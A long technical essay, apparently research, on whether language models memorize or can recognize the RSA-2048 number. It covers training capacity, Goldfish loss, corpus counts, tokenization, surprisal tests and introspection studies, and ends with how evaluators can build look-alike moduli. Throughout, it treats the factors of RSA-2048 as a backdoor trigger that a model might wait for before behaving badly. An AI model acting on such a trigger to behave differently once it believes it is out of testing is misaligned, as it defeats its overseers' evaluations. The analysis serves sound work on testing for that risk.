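A model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters would have room for about 2.6 million numbers of this size. Morris and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits per parameter, which would raise the figure for RSA-2048 to about 1,000 parameters and change nothing important. (A model with only 570 parameters couldn't recite the number. The calculation gives its share of the space in a much larger model.)

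A model with enough capacity to store a string may still need to read it many times to memorize it. Each model in the experiment trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, or about two billion readings in total. The largest dataset Morris and colleagues describe had eight million strings, so each string came up about 256 times. Even then, the model they examined hadn't reached its full capacity, and they expected it to memorize more with further training.

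Real training data also contains far more than a model can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about a two-thousandth of the size of that text. They ran similar experiments on ordinary web text, after carefully removing duplicates. Once the dataset was large enough, their models reproduced passages from it hardly more often than passages that weren't in it.

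This suggests that a model couldn't recite RSA-2048 after seeing one copy in a huge dataset, even if it had room to store the number. Each copy moves the weights a little towards predicting the number, and training on other text can partly undo this before the next copy arrives. With more copies, the model has more chances to learn the digits. Learning them also reduces the training loss (the quantity that training is designed to minimize) by more, because each copy the model fails to predict adds as much as 2,048 bits to the loss.

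### Training that suppresses memorization

Developers often don't want models to recite their training data, for privacy and copyright reasons. The simplest measure is to remove duplicate documents before training, but this may have little effect on a number that appears in many otherwise different documents. Developers can also filter the model's output to block any run of words that occurs in the training data. Hartmann and colleagues note that small changes, such as different spacing, can get past such a filter. Filtering also doesn't change the weights, so a model that can't recite RSA-2048 to a user may still have it stored.

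A more thorough approach changes the training itself. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe Apertus, a pair of open models from Switzerland with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both with a method called the Goldfish loss. Normally, a model learns from every token in a text. The Goldfish loss skips some of them:

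loss = −(1/|G|) · Σ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here P is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given all the earlier tokens. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it is masked, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Apertus masks about 2 per cent of tokens and chooses them by hashing the 50 tokens before each, so a repeated passage has the same tokens masked every time. The model is never trained to predict those tokens from that passage, so it has to guess them when reciting it, and one wrong guess can cause errors in everything that follows.

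To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, to the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They gave the models between 50 and 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original. Their score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the original appears in the output in the right order, allowing for gaps. Passages the models had never seen scored about 0.18, since any two English texts share some words. In a detailed test of the larger model with greedy decoding, passages it had seen 128 times scored 0.188.

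That result is striking for a model with 70 billion parameters, given that GPT-2 learned some strings from ten copies. But the comparison is with unseen passages, and no equally large model was trained in the ordinary way on the same data, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the effect comes from the Goldfish loss.

The test passages were also prose. The gaps should matter even more for digits, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence but can't guess a missing digit this way. At three digits per token, RSA-2048 takes 206 tokens, and the 50 tokens before each of the last 156 contain only digits of the number. If the digits always appear in one unbroken string and split into tokens in the same way, the gaps among these 156 tokens are the same on every page.

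With 2 per cent of the tokens masked, the expected number of permanent gaps is about three, and the chance of having none is about 4 per cent. The chance of guessing three gaps correctly is one in a billion. If each digit is its own token, there would be about 11 gaps, and the chance of guessing them all is one in 100 billion. Under these assumptions, a model trained like Apertus would almost certainly fail the strict check, however many copies it had seen.

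The model might still pass the tolerant test. If it guessed wrong at three gaps but returned to the correct sequence after each, it would get about 608 of the 617 digits right, which is easily enough. It's doubtful that it would return to the sequence, though, because the Apertus models didn't do so with prose.

The Goldfish loss also has a known weakness that could let a model memorize the whole number. In a test of 10,672 passages, 22 had a score of at least 0.7, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts appear many times on the web with different line breaks and spacing. A single extra line break changes the hash for the next 50 tokens, and so changes which of them are masked. If web pages break RSA-2048 into lines at different places, a model could learn from one page the digits that were masked on another.

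## Have models seen RSA-2048 often enough, and in what form?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often RSA-2048 occurs in any language model's training data. A large web corpus probably contains dozens of copies or more, judging by the places that print the number. The copies break lines at different points, which changes the tokens a model has to learn.

### Who prints all 617 digits?

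Wikipedia's article on the RSA numbers is probably the main source. It prints the numbers in full, with RSA-2048 last, and many other sites republish Wikipedia's text. Developers also tend to include Wikipedia in training data deliberately, and some repeat it several times because they consider it high quality.

Many other pages about RSA-2048 don't contain its digits. MathWorld's table of the challenge numbers gives their names, lengths and prizes. The online catalogue Barton contributed to has a second entry for RSA-2048, from 2020, which abbreviates the number as Barton's does. Forum answers about factoring may include some full copies, but a link to Wikipedia is easier to post than 617 digits.

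Programmers have a practical reason to copy the whole number. Some cryptographic schemes need a modulus whose factors nobody knows, not even the person who sets up the scheme. If that person made the modulus by multiplying two primes, users would have to trust them to forget the primes. Using RSA-2048 avoids this problem, provided that RSA Laboratories destroyed its record of the factors.

One such scheme is a cryptographic accumulator, which condenses a set of items into a single number. The user turns each item into a prime number xᵢ, picks a starting number g and computes

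A = g^(x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ) mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder on division by the modulus N. To prove that x₁ is in the set, someone computes the same expression without x₁ in the exponent and publishes the result, w. Anyone can then check that w^x₁ mod N equals A. A person who knows the factors p and q of N can compute (p − 1)(q − 1) and use it to forge a w for an item that was never in the set. In Zerocoin, a scheme for anonymous payments, the items are coins, so this person could spend coins that don't exist.

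Verifiable delay functions, which force a computation to take a minimum amount of time, also need a modulus whose factors nobody knows. A common design computes x^(2^T) mod N by squaring T times in sequence. Someone who knows the factors p and q can shorten the exponent first and skip nearly all the work. Code for these functions is therefore another natural place to look for RSA-2048.

Zerocoin has spread copies of the number. The settings file *chainparams.cpp* of Helium, a cryptocurrency from 2018, contains all 617 digits, and they match Wikipedia's. Helium's developers probably inherited the number from PIVX, an older currency whose code they built on. They seem to have had little use for it, since they set Zerocoin's start date on Helium's main network to December 2099. The number can spread whenever someone copies a currency's code, whether or not the new currency needs it. *A Cryptographic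 Flaw in Zerocoin (and Two Critical Coding Issues)*, a 2018 paper from the German university FAU, lists five currencies that used Zerocoin at the time: Zcoin, PIVX, SmartCash, Zoin and Hexxcoin. They may not all have used RSA-2048 as their modulus.

Accumulator libraries are another source. A Go package listed on pkg.go.dev includes the digits, with a note that they come from Wikipedia. Cambrian offers RSA-2048 as a ready-made option in a Rust library and links to the same Wikipedia article. Ruby Toolbox's *RSA Accumulator for Ruby* describes a library that lets programmers choose between the modulus from RSA Laboratories and a random one. Libraries probably add fewer copies than currencies do, because programmers who use a library refer to the number by name instead of pasting the digits.

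### How to count the copies

Researchers have the tools to count copies of the number in public corpora. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts exact strings in collections of trillions of tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that covers 46 terabytes of text: the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and three web snapshots that the non-profit Common Crawl took in early 2025. It can count a 1,000-character string in 8 seconds in one of the snapshots and in 25 seconds in DCLM-baseline, so RSA-2048 is not too long to search for.

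A search for the full number would still miss most of the copies described above, because it would find only unbroken copies and both Wikipedia and Helium split the digits. Nik Khah (2026) had a similar problem in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* when counting passages from famous novels in two open corpora. Searching for a 140-word paragraph typically returned zero matches, even though the corpora contained many copies of the book, because a moved line break or a different quotation mark prevents a match. Nik Khah therefore counted sentences of 10 to 16 words, and treated even those counts as minimums.

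It would be better to search for a short piece of the number that falls inside a single line in every common layout. Xu and colleagues search for leaked test questions in a similar way, using 50-character pieces of each question. For RSA-2048, 20 digits would be enough, because there are 10^20 possible strings of 20 digits and at most 4.6 × 10^13 places in 46 terabytes where a chance match could begin. Searching for pieces from the beginning, middle and end would also show how many copies are incomplete.

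Infini-gram mini searches raw characters, while the original Infini-gram searches tokens, so the original's results depend more on how the query is written. *Counting Clues* (2025) used the original to count medical terms and had to combine four versions of each term, because a leading space or a capital letter changes the tokens. If an index groups digits in threes, a piece from the middle of RSA-2048 can be grouped in three ways, and a search would have to cover them all.

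Searching for the name instead of the digits would greatly overcount copies of the number, because the name also refers to a key size. BoringSSL, a cryptography library, uses "Rsa2048" this way, as does much other software and documentation, so a model may well have seen the name thousands of times for every copy of the number.

Even a careful count in one corpus might be a poor estimate of the count in another. Nik Khah found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the counts of 747 sentences from six novels in the Pile and their counts in OLMo-mix, the main training corpus of the open OLMo-2 models. One sentence from *Moby Dick* had about 100 copies in OLMo-mix and about 10 in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories had 5 in OLMo-mix and 14 in the Pile. A developer who includes a lot of source code might have several times as many copies of RSA-2048 as one who relies on web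 pages.

A model might or might not memorize RSA-2048 from a few dozen copies. The largest GPT-2 reproduced much easier strings with about that many copies, but the passages that the larger Pythia model had memorized usually had far more. Current models are generally much larger than either, so they are more likely to memorize a string from fewer copies, but nobody has measured how many they would need to memorize one like RSA-2048.

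Nik Khah tested whether a model predicts prose sentences from its training data more easily than nearly identical sentences that were not in it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model with 1 billion parameters scored only 0.57 for sentences with 100 to 999 copies, no better than for sentences with fewer than ten. It scored 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

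Digits might leave a trace after fewer repetitions. Grammar and meaning don't help a model predict RSA-2048, so even a partial memory of the number would noticeably improve its predictions.

### What filters and deduplication leave

Before training, developers discard pages that look like junk, and a simple filter can remove a page because it is full of digits.

One well-known set of rules, which DeepMind published in 2021 for its Gopher model, removes a document if its average word length is less than three or more than ten characters, or if fewer than 80 per cent of its words contain a letter. The 54 numbers on Wikipedia's list have 16,212 digits in total, and the known factors of 26 of them add about 5,000. Suppose a page contains these 21,000 digits in lines of 76, each of which counts as a word, along with 4,000 ordinary words of five letters. The average word length is then about 9.6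 characters, and the page just passes. With 3,500 ordinary words, the average is 10.2 and the page fails.

So a small change in the surrounding text could determine whether a web copy of the Wikipedia article stays in the corpus. This matters less for Wikipedia itself, because developers often take its text from official downloads and don't apply the web filters to it. The filters would be much more likely to remove pages that consist almost entirely of the number.

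Source code goes through different filters. When OpenAI built Codex, a 2021 programming model, it removed files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters and files with any line longer than 1,000. Helium's file has 555 lines averaging about 45 characters, so it would pass easily. Even a line containing the whole number unbroken would be under the 1,000-character limit.

Deduplicating whole documents removes exact mirrors of the Wikipedia article, but it may keep the settings files of two related currencies because they differ in names, dates and addresses. A stricter method deletes repeats of any long run of tokens, for instance 50, across the corpus, which could remove most copies of RSA-2048.

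The number of copies the stricter method removes depends on their layout. Two copies in Wikipedia's layout have the same tokens throughout, so the method removes one. But if digits form tokens in groups of three, Wikipedia's copy and Helium's share no run of 50 tokens, because a line of 76 digits has only 26 tokens, and the method keeps both. It therefore tends to keep one copy in each layout, and copies in different layouts reinforce each other least.

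### The same digits, different tokens

Wikipedia prints RSA-2048 in eight lines of 76 digits and a final line of nine. Helium's code builds it by joining strings of 98, 112, 112, 112, 112 and 71 digits. After the first 203 digits, the Go package mostly uses strings of 106. A model that reads digits in groups of three may therefore get different groups from each source, even though the number is the same.

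A tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) might group digits in threes from the left and start again after every break. Wikipedia starts a new line after every 76 digits of RSA-2048. The first line ends in 0, and the second begins 7595556264. In the unbroken number, the tokens at this point are 075, 955, 562 and 640, but after a line break they are 759, 555, 626 and 401. Because 76 is one more than a multiple of three, each new line shifts the grouping by one more digit, so only the first, fourth and seventh lines are grouped as in the unbroken number.

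| Layout | Digit tokens | Unbroken number's tokens that also appear, in place |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 206 | all 206 |
| Wikipedia | 211 | 75 |
| Helium | 209 | 93 |

The token counts leave out separators. Wikipedia's eight line breaks bring its total to 219 if each takes one token. Helium's quotation marks and line breaks also add tokens.

Wikipedia and Helium group about 290 of the 617 digits the same way. They never agree after the 456th digit, so the two layouts train the model on different tokens for the last quarter of the number. Suppose a model reads 40 copies in Wikipedia's layout and 20 in Helium's. It sees the tokens at the start of the number 60 times, but for the final 161 digits it sees one sequence 40 times and another 20 times. A raw count of 60 exposures would overstate how much training the model had on the full number.

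Seeing the number in one layout may still help a model learn it in another, at least somewhat. Language models learn something about which digits make up a token, so a model might store the digits in a form that doesn't depend entirely on how they are grouped. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works for long numbers.

If a model has memorized RSA-2048 in only one layout, a tester can ask for that layout. The model could write the number in lines of 76 digits, as on Wikipedia, and then copy the lines into a single string. It might do much worse if asked for the number "without line breaks".

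Tokenizers divide digits in different ways. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 group them in threes from the left. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 give each digit its own token, so a break in the number adds a separator but leaves the digit tokens unchanged. In GPT-2 and Pythia, digit tokens vary in length and depend mostly on nearby digits, so a break usually affects only the tokens close to it. Outsiders often can't directly inspect the tokenizers of the closed models of 2026.

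A tokenizer could also group digits from the right, as people do when they put commas in a number. The unbroken RSA-2048 would then begin with 25 and 195 instead of 251 and 959, and Wikipedia's second, fifth, eighth and ninth lines would match the grouping of the unbroken number.

Hexadecimal copies would be harder to combine with the others. Programmers often write large numbers in this notation, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. In hexadecimal, RSA-2048 has 512 characters and begins C797. No short stretch of the hexadecimal version corresponds to a short stretch of the decimal one, so a model that had memorized only the hexadecimal version would have to convert either the whole number or the decimal product before comparing the two.

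For an earlier version of Zerocoin, Helium's code reads the decimal digits of RSA-2048 as if they were hexadecimal, which gives a different number with 743 decimal digits. This doesn't change the text of the file, so a model trained on it still sees the correct digits of RSA-2048.

### Neighbours and faulty copies

RSA-2048 is most easily confused with RSA-617, which comes just before it on Wikipedia and is introduced in almost the same words. Both have 617 digits and 2,048 bits, so a request for "the 617-digit RSA number" could refer to either. RSA-617 begins 2270180129 and ends 2221349733.

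A model is probably most likely to confuse RSA-2048 with RSA-617 at the start. Once it has written 2519590847, those digits identify the number as RSA-2048, because a run that long is very unlikely to occur in RSA-617 as well. But if it begins with 227, it may continue with RSA-617 without correcting itself. A tester who compared the result only with RSA-2048 would then mistake a perfect recitation of RSA-617 for random guessing.

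A model that had stored RSA-617 under the name RSA-2048 would wait for the factors of RSA-617, which nobody has announced either.

A model might also confuse RSA-2048 with the modulus of LCS35, a puzzle Ron Rivest set in 1999. The puzzle requires 79,685,186,856,218 successive squarings, so it works much like a verifiable delay function. Some descriptions give the modulus as 616 digits or 2,048 bits, but these can't both be right, because the smallest 2,048-bit number has 617 digits. A model that knows the exact length of RSA-2048 can therefore rule out this modulus.

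Mistaking the LCS35 modulus for RSA-2048 would matter more than the RSA-617 mistake, because an evaluator could trigger the model with factors that people can already obtain. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved the LCS35 puzzle in 2019, and the decrypted message includes information about the factors of the puzzle's modulus.

Faulty copies of RSA-2048 itself may also exist, although none is known. All of Helium's digits match Wikipedia's, and so do the last 414 digits in the Go package. These matches are weak evidence that copies in general are accurate, because careful programmers paste a long number instead of retyping it. The Go package's digits also came from Wikipedia, so they don't independently confirm Wikipedia's.

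Small errors get onto reference sites. MathWorld mentions the factorization of "RSA-674" in November 2005, but the challenge had no such number, and the one factored that month was RSA-640. A wrong digit in the middle of RSA-2048 would be much harder to spot, and an accumulator would usually still run with the wrong modulus, because the check on w works for any N.

Language models may themselves introduce faulty copies. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes how models that write code can corrupt long data without any visible failure by skipping items, stopping too early or repeating themselves. If a programmer asks a model for code that uses RSA-2048 and publishes it unchecked, any error in the number may end up in the training data of later models.

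One faulty copy among many correct ones would probably do little harm, since the model would see the correct digits more often. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes, a wrong digit changes only one token, but a dropped digit shifts the grouping and changes nearly every token until the next break. People could also plant many wrong copies.

### Has anyone asked a model for the number?

No one seems to have published an attempt to make a language model recite RSA-2048. This leaves open whether any model can do it, since a researcher who tried and failed might not have reported it.

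The closest thing to a natural example is LLMpedia's *RSA Challenge*, an encyclopedia article that Meta's Llama 3.3-70B wrote without looking anything up. But an encyclopedia article is a poor test of recall, because a model can write a good one about the challenge without giving any of the numbers.

In another, informal experiment, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) on 1,000 examples that taught it a digit sequence in small pieces. It then wrote 100 digits in a row without a mistake, so a model doesn't have to see a long number in one stretch to learn it. But those examples were made for the purpose, while in ordinary training RSA-2048 is scattered among billions of unrelated pages. The 100 digits are also less than a sixth of RSA-2048's length.

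## Can a model recognize the number without being able to recite it?

A model that can't recite RSA-2048 may still be able to tell it from other numbers. One wrong group of digits can make the rest of a recitation wrong, but when the model is shown the number, it predicts each token from the correct digits before it. A gap in its memory then causes one wrong prediction, which doesn't carry over to the next.

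A model that doesn't know three of the 206 tokens of RSA-2048 must guess all three correctly to recite the number. If it reads the number instead, it can still predict the other 203 tokens.

### Counting surprise in bits

Researchers measure how badly a model predicted a token by the token's surprise, or information content. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula:

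I(wₜ) = −log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gave to token wₜ after reading everything before it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token that the model was certain of costs 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one.

If the model can't predict the next three digits at all, it gives each of the 1,000 possible groups a probability of about 0.1 per cent, and the actual group has a surprisal of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A remembered group has a surprisal close to zero. The table shows the total surprisal over all the digits of a number, assuming that the model gives each remembered group a probability of 99 per cent and spreads the last 1 per cent evenly over the other 999 groups.

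| What the model reads | What it remembers of RSA-2048 | Extra surprise, compared with reading a perfectly remembered RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 with one digit changed | everything | about 17 bits |
| RSA-2048 | all but three groups | about 30 bits |
| A number that differs after the first 305 digits | everything | about 1,036 bits |
| RSA-2048 | only the first 305 digits | about 1,036 bits |
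| An unrelated 617-digit number | everything | about 2,050 bits |

The 1,036-bit figure counts 312 unknown digits at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, each. This assumes that the model stops predicting the remembered digits once the number differs from them. If it kept predicting them, each wrong group would add closer to 17 bits and the total would be higher.

Total surprise is a very strong test for telling RSA-2048 apart from unrelated numbers. Blind guessing gives every 617-digit string a total surprise of about 2,050 bits. A model's probabilities for all these strings can't add up to more than 1, so at most one string in 2^k can have a total k or more bits below that. For k = 40, that is about one in a trillion. A model could lower its total surprise for RSA-2048 by about 40 bits by remembering four groups of three digits.

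A model could recognize the number even if its memory were too weak to produce a single correct group. Suppose that at every step it gives the right group a probability of 1 per cent, ten times better than chance, but gives some wrong group a slightly higher one. Greedy decoding would then get every group wrong, but RSA-2048 would still take about 680 fewer bits to encode under the model than an unrelated number.

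The total is much less useful against a number designed to resemble RSA-2048. A look-alike modulus with the same first 305 digits gets credit for everything the model remembers about those digits, which can be up to 1,013 bits, so it easily passes a 40-bit threshold. Only memory of the remaining digits can distinguish the two numbers, so a model that remembers only the first 305 gives both about the same total. Such partial memory is plausible, since Pythia's accuracy on IP addresses fell from each group of digits to the next.

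A single changed digit is even harder to detect. If the model has memorized the whole number, a threshold loose enough to allow for three gaps in memory would also accept a version with one changed digit. The position and height of each spike are more informative than the total. An unknown group adds about 10 bits, while one that contradicts a firm memory adds about 17, so a spike well above 10 bits suggests a conflict between the number and the memory. It doesn't show which of them is wrong. A changed digit may also disturb the next few predictions, because the model uses the preceding digits to find its place.

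### What an outside observer can detect

Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can do this calculation. Researchers use similar ones for membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data. They often report the result as an AUC, which here is the chance that a random text from the training data scores as more familiar than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

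*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured how membership inference depends on how often a text appears in the training data, by randomly assigning texts to appear between 0 and 256 times. The table shows how well the loss (the average surprise per token) separated the inserted texts from the excluded ones, for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
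|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Recognition also took fewer copies than recitation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages with 4 copies in its training data. A test of exact continuation showed no effect until 16 copies.

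A few dozen copies of RSA-2048 would fall between the rows for 16 and 64, where recognition goes from fair to nearly perfect. But Wei and colleagues also found that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the whole corpus. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as were used for this model, so it would take about 1,900 copies in Llama 3's corpus to match the frequency of 64 copies in this one. Larger models memorize from fewer copies, which offsets some of the difference. Timing also matters, because the finished model had forgotten texts that Wei and colleagues inserted only in the first quarter of training.

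A test can sometimes detect that a text was in a model's training data even when the model has almost no chance of reproducing it. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. To decide whether a text was in one model's training data, they compared that model's loss with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained on the text and some not. With a single pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Of the 1,000 texts the test ranked most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. Even for the one of those 713 that the model was most likely to continue correctly for 50 tokens, it would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of one exact continuation.

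An ordinary sentence may have a low loss because the model has memorized it or because it is easy to guess, and the reference models help to tell which. This ambiguity hardly arises with RSA-2048, because nobody can guess random digits. An unfamiliar 617-digit number should have a loss of about 10 bits per group, and an observer can check this by generating thousands of such numbers. Membership inference should therefore work better for RSA-2048 than for equally well memorized prose.

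A positive result would not show how much of the number the model knows. Hartmann and colleagues point out that successful membership inference shows that a model has memorized something about a text, but not what. The observer would have to look at the surprise for each group to see whether the memory extends past the first half.

### Can the model use what the observer sees?

This doesn't show that the model can report that it recognizes a number, or behave differently because it does. The observer reads the probabilities from outside, does arithmetic on them and picks a threshold. To do either, the model would have to do something equivalent while processing the text.

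The best evidence that models can recognize text they can't recite comes from multiple-choice tests. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed chat models a passage from a book and three paraphrases, and asked which was the original. It repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models favour certain answer letters. To test recitation, it also gave the models the first 32 tokens of passages and counted a continuation as correct if it was more than 80 per cent similar to the original. The table gives the results for older bestsellers that the models had probably seen in training.

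| Model | Chose the original (chance: 25%) | Continued the passage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% | 1.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | 73% | 8.0% |

Ten people who tried the multiple-choice task got about 34 per cent right, so the originals didn't simply stand out as better writing. But Claude may have partly been recognizing its own style, since Claude 2.0 wrote the paraphrases. When ChatGPT wrote them instead, the AUC for separating old books from new ones using Claude 2.1's answers fell from 0.948 to 0.884.

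Choosing among four options is also easier than what the trigger requires. A model that reads two claimed factors has only one product to judge, with no alternatives to compare it to, so it needs some sense of how familiar a number must seem to count as RSA-2048.

Experiments that compare a model's answers with its own probabilities are less encouraging. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They computed which sentence in a pair each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which sentence was better. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

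Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. They found the same result in a second experiment, where models chose between two next words. Some of the sequences in that experiment were randomly picked words, which are closer to a string of digits than sentences are. The texts were not memorized, though, and Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models might do better.

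Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. *Don't Ask* (2026) reviews research which found that models' stated confidence clusters in a narrow, high range and agrees only weakly or moderately with their token probabilities. A model that says it is 95 per cent sure a number is RSA-2048 may say much the same about a similar-looking number.

Some studies report that models can detect changes in their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined one in which researchers planted a concept directly in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and asked whether it detected anything. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often did. But they also reported tampering when Singh and colleagues left the activations alone and only wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. When the models could choose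 a separate answer for that case, neither could reliably tell the two apart. The models seem to detect that something is unusual without identifying what. That would be little help in recognizing RSA-2048, since 617 digits in a row are unusual whether or not the model has seen them before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, describes the evidence as mixed on whether models have special access to their own states.

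### Does recognition require introspection?

The results on introspection may matter less than they seem to, because "Is this number RSA-2048?" is a question about the text. Singh and colleagues point out that a model also relies on its internal states when it judges whether a review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They also note that a model could correctly report tampering without monitoring itself, by following a simple rule that triggers a report whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. A model would need only such a rule to behave badly whenever a long number was unexpectedly predictable.

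There must also be some internal difference for the rule to use. If a model predicts the 150th group of RSA-2048 correctly, and would predict something else after different digits, then its internal state at that point depends on whether it has read the right digits. In principle, the model can also compare its predictions with the text that follows. Language models process text in layers, and higher layers can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. If a middle layer has already predicted the next group, later layers can compare that prediction with the actual group.

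It is unclear whether any model makes this comparison for long numbers. Huang and colleagues altered the internal states of small models at many places while the models continued memorized text. They found that the information was spread over many tokens and that no single state held the whole passage. A model might therefore be able to predict the next digit at each point in RSA-2048 without having a single signal that identifies the number. Ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the next digits and hardly ever for judging whether a number is genuine. If Christiano is right that training improves only what it exercises, a model could remember the digits well and still never learn to act on recognizing them.

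A model can also find a number familiar without knowing which number it is. RSA-617 is probably about as familiar to a model as RSA-2048, so a trigger that responded to any familiar 617-digit number could fire on the wrong factors. To avoid this, the model has to get from the digits to the name, but pages such as Wikipedia's give the name first, which trains it in the other direction. Direction mattered in an experiment by Wei and colleagues, who inserted chats under random usernames into training data. The models did little better than chance at choosing which of ten descriptions of people matched a username, but when they had to match a description to one of ten usernames, the best model was right 34 per cent of the time for chats with 64 copies. This is only a loose parallel, because the descriptions weren't in the training data and the models had to infer them from the chats.

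### Labels, layouts and earlier copies

A label can make recognition easier or harder. If a text introduces a number as RSA-2048, the label helps the model recall the real digits, so wrong digits should be more surprising. But the model may also treat the label as true. Singh and colleagues examined a study in which prompts contradicted facts that models had learned, for instance by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The models had to predict the strength of their own stored answer, or of the competing claim, by choosing one of three classes. Llama 3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the stored answer, while a simple classifier that saw only the names involved, such as France and Rome, was right 50 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that this reflects how common the names are, since earlier research links a fact's frequency both to how well models recall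 it and to how readily they follow a prompt that contradicts it. The digits of RSA-2048 appear far less often than the capital of France, so a model may readily accept a false label.

An unfamiliar layout also weakens the signal. When Wei and colleagues inserted some test questions into a model's training data in multiple-choice form and later asked them as fill-in-the-blank questions, the model did worse on them than on questions it had never seen. For RSA-2048, suppose a model has learned only Wikipedia's layout, reads digits in threes, and can't transfer its memory to a different grouping. If the number is written without line breaks, the model would recognize only the 75 groups from Wikipedia's first, fourth and seventh lines. That still saves up to about 750 bits, enough to rule out an unrelated number. But a look-alike with the same first 305 digits contains the first and fourth lines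 in full, so only the 25 groups of the seventh line could distinguish it from RSA-2048. That cuts the difference from 1,036 bits to about 250, assuming the model can find its place again after two lines of unfamiliar groups.

Surprise is also informative only the first time a number appears in a text. Language models are good at copying, so any number is predictable the second time it appears, whether or not the model had memorized it. If a message quotes a look-alike modulus and the model then multiplies the factors and writes out the same number, all the digits will seem highly predictable. A model that took this for recognition would accept any modulus an evaluator quoted.

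Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make recitation rarer without removing the memory. *ParaPO* (2025) describes a post-training method designed to reduce verbatim reproduction of training data. Huang and colleagues took a small model that had memorized the 50 tokens following certain prompts and tried to make it forget them. After one method, the model still reproduced an average of 19 of the 50 tokens when given the original prompt, and an average of 35 when given the best of many prompts that started or stopped at slightly different places. Training a model to refuse to recite RSA-2048 may therefore leave much of its ability to recognize the number intact.

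No one seems to have published a test of whether a language model can tell RSA-2048 from another 617-digit number. A large model that has learned even a small part of RSA-2048 could probably reject an unrelated number, if training has taught it to use what it remembers. A number with the same first half would be much harder to reject, and a model that relied on familiarity alone would probably accept it.

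## Can an evaluator build a look-alike modulus with known factors?

An evaluator can make a number that shares the first half of RSA-2048 and has two known prime factors in about a second on an ordinary computer, without factoring anything.

### Matching the first half

Write N for RSA-2048. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a random prime p with 309 digits.
2. Divide N by p.
3. Take the next prime above N/p as q, and multiply p by q.

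N is about 2.52 × 10^616, so if p lies between 10^308 and 2.52 × 10^308, q also has 309 digits. Primes of this size are about 710 apart on average, so q is typically about 710 above N/p. That makes the product too large by about 710 × p. For p near 1.6 × 10^308, the excess is about 1.1 × 10^311, which has 312 digits. Adding it to N changes only the last 312 of the 617 digits and leaves the first 305 alone. (Roughly one time in nine, the addition carries over into the 305th digit, and the evaluator can start again with another p.)

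The same construction works with small numbers. Let N = 99,021,917 and p = 9,901. Then N/p is about 10,001.2, and the next prime is 10,007. The product 9,901 × 10,007 is 99,079,307, which exceeds N by 57,390. This five-digit difference leaves the first three of N's eight digits unchanged. N's own factors are 9,929 and 9,973, but the construction never uses them.

The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra published a method of this kind in 1998, for other purposes. If everyone's RSA modulus starts with the same digits, nobody has to store or send those digits. The fixed part can instead hold the owner's name or account number. *Generating RSA moduli including a predetermined portion* (Lenstra, 2002), a patent application, limits the fixed part to K/2 − ln(K/2) bits for a K-bit modulus. For a 2,048-bit modulus, the limit is 1,017 bits, or about 306 decimal digits.

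Lenstra also mentions a slower variant that fixes slightly more digits. It discards p whenever the first q isn't prime, instead of moving q up to the next prime. The product then exceeds N by less than p, so the evaluator would match about 308 leading digits after trying some 700 values of p.

### Matching the end, or both ends

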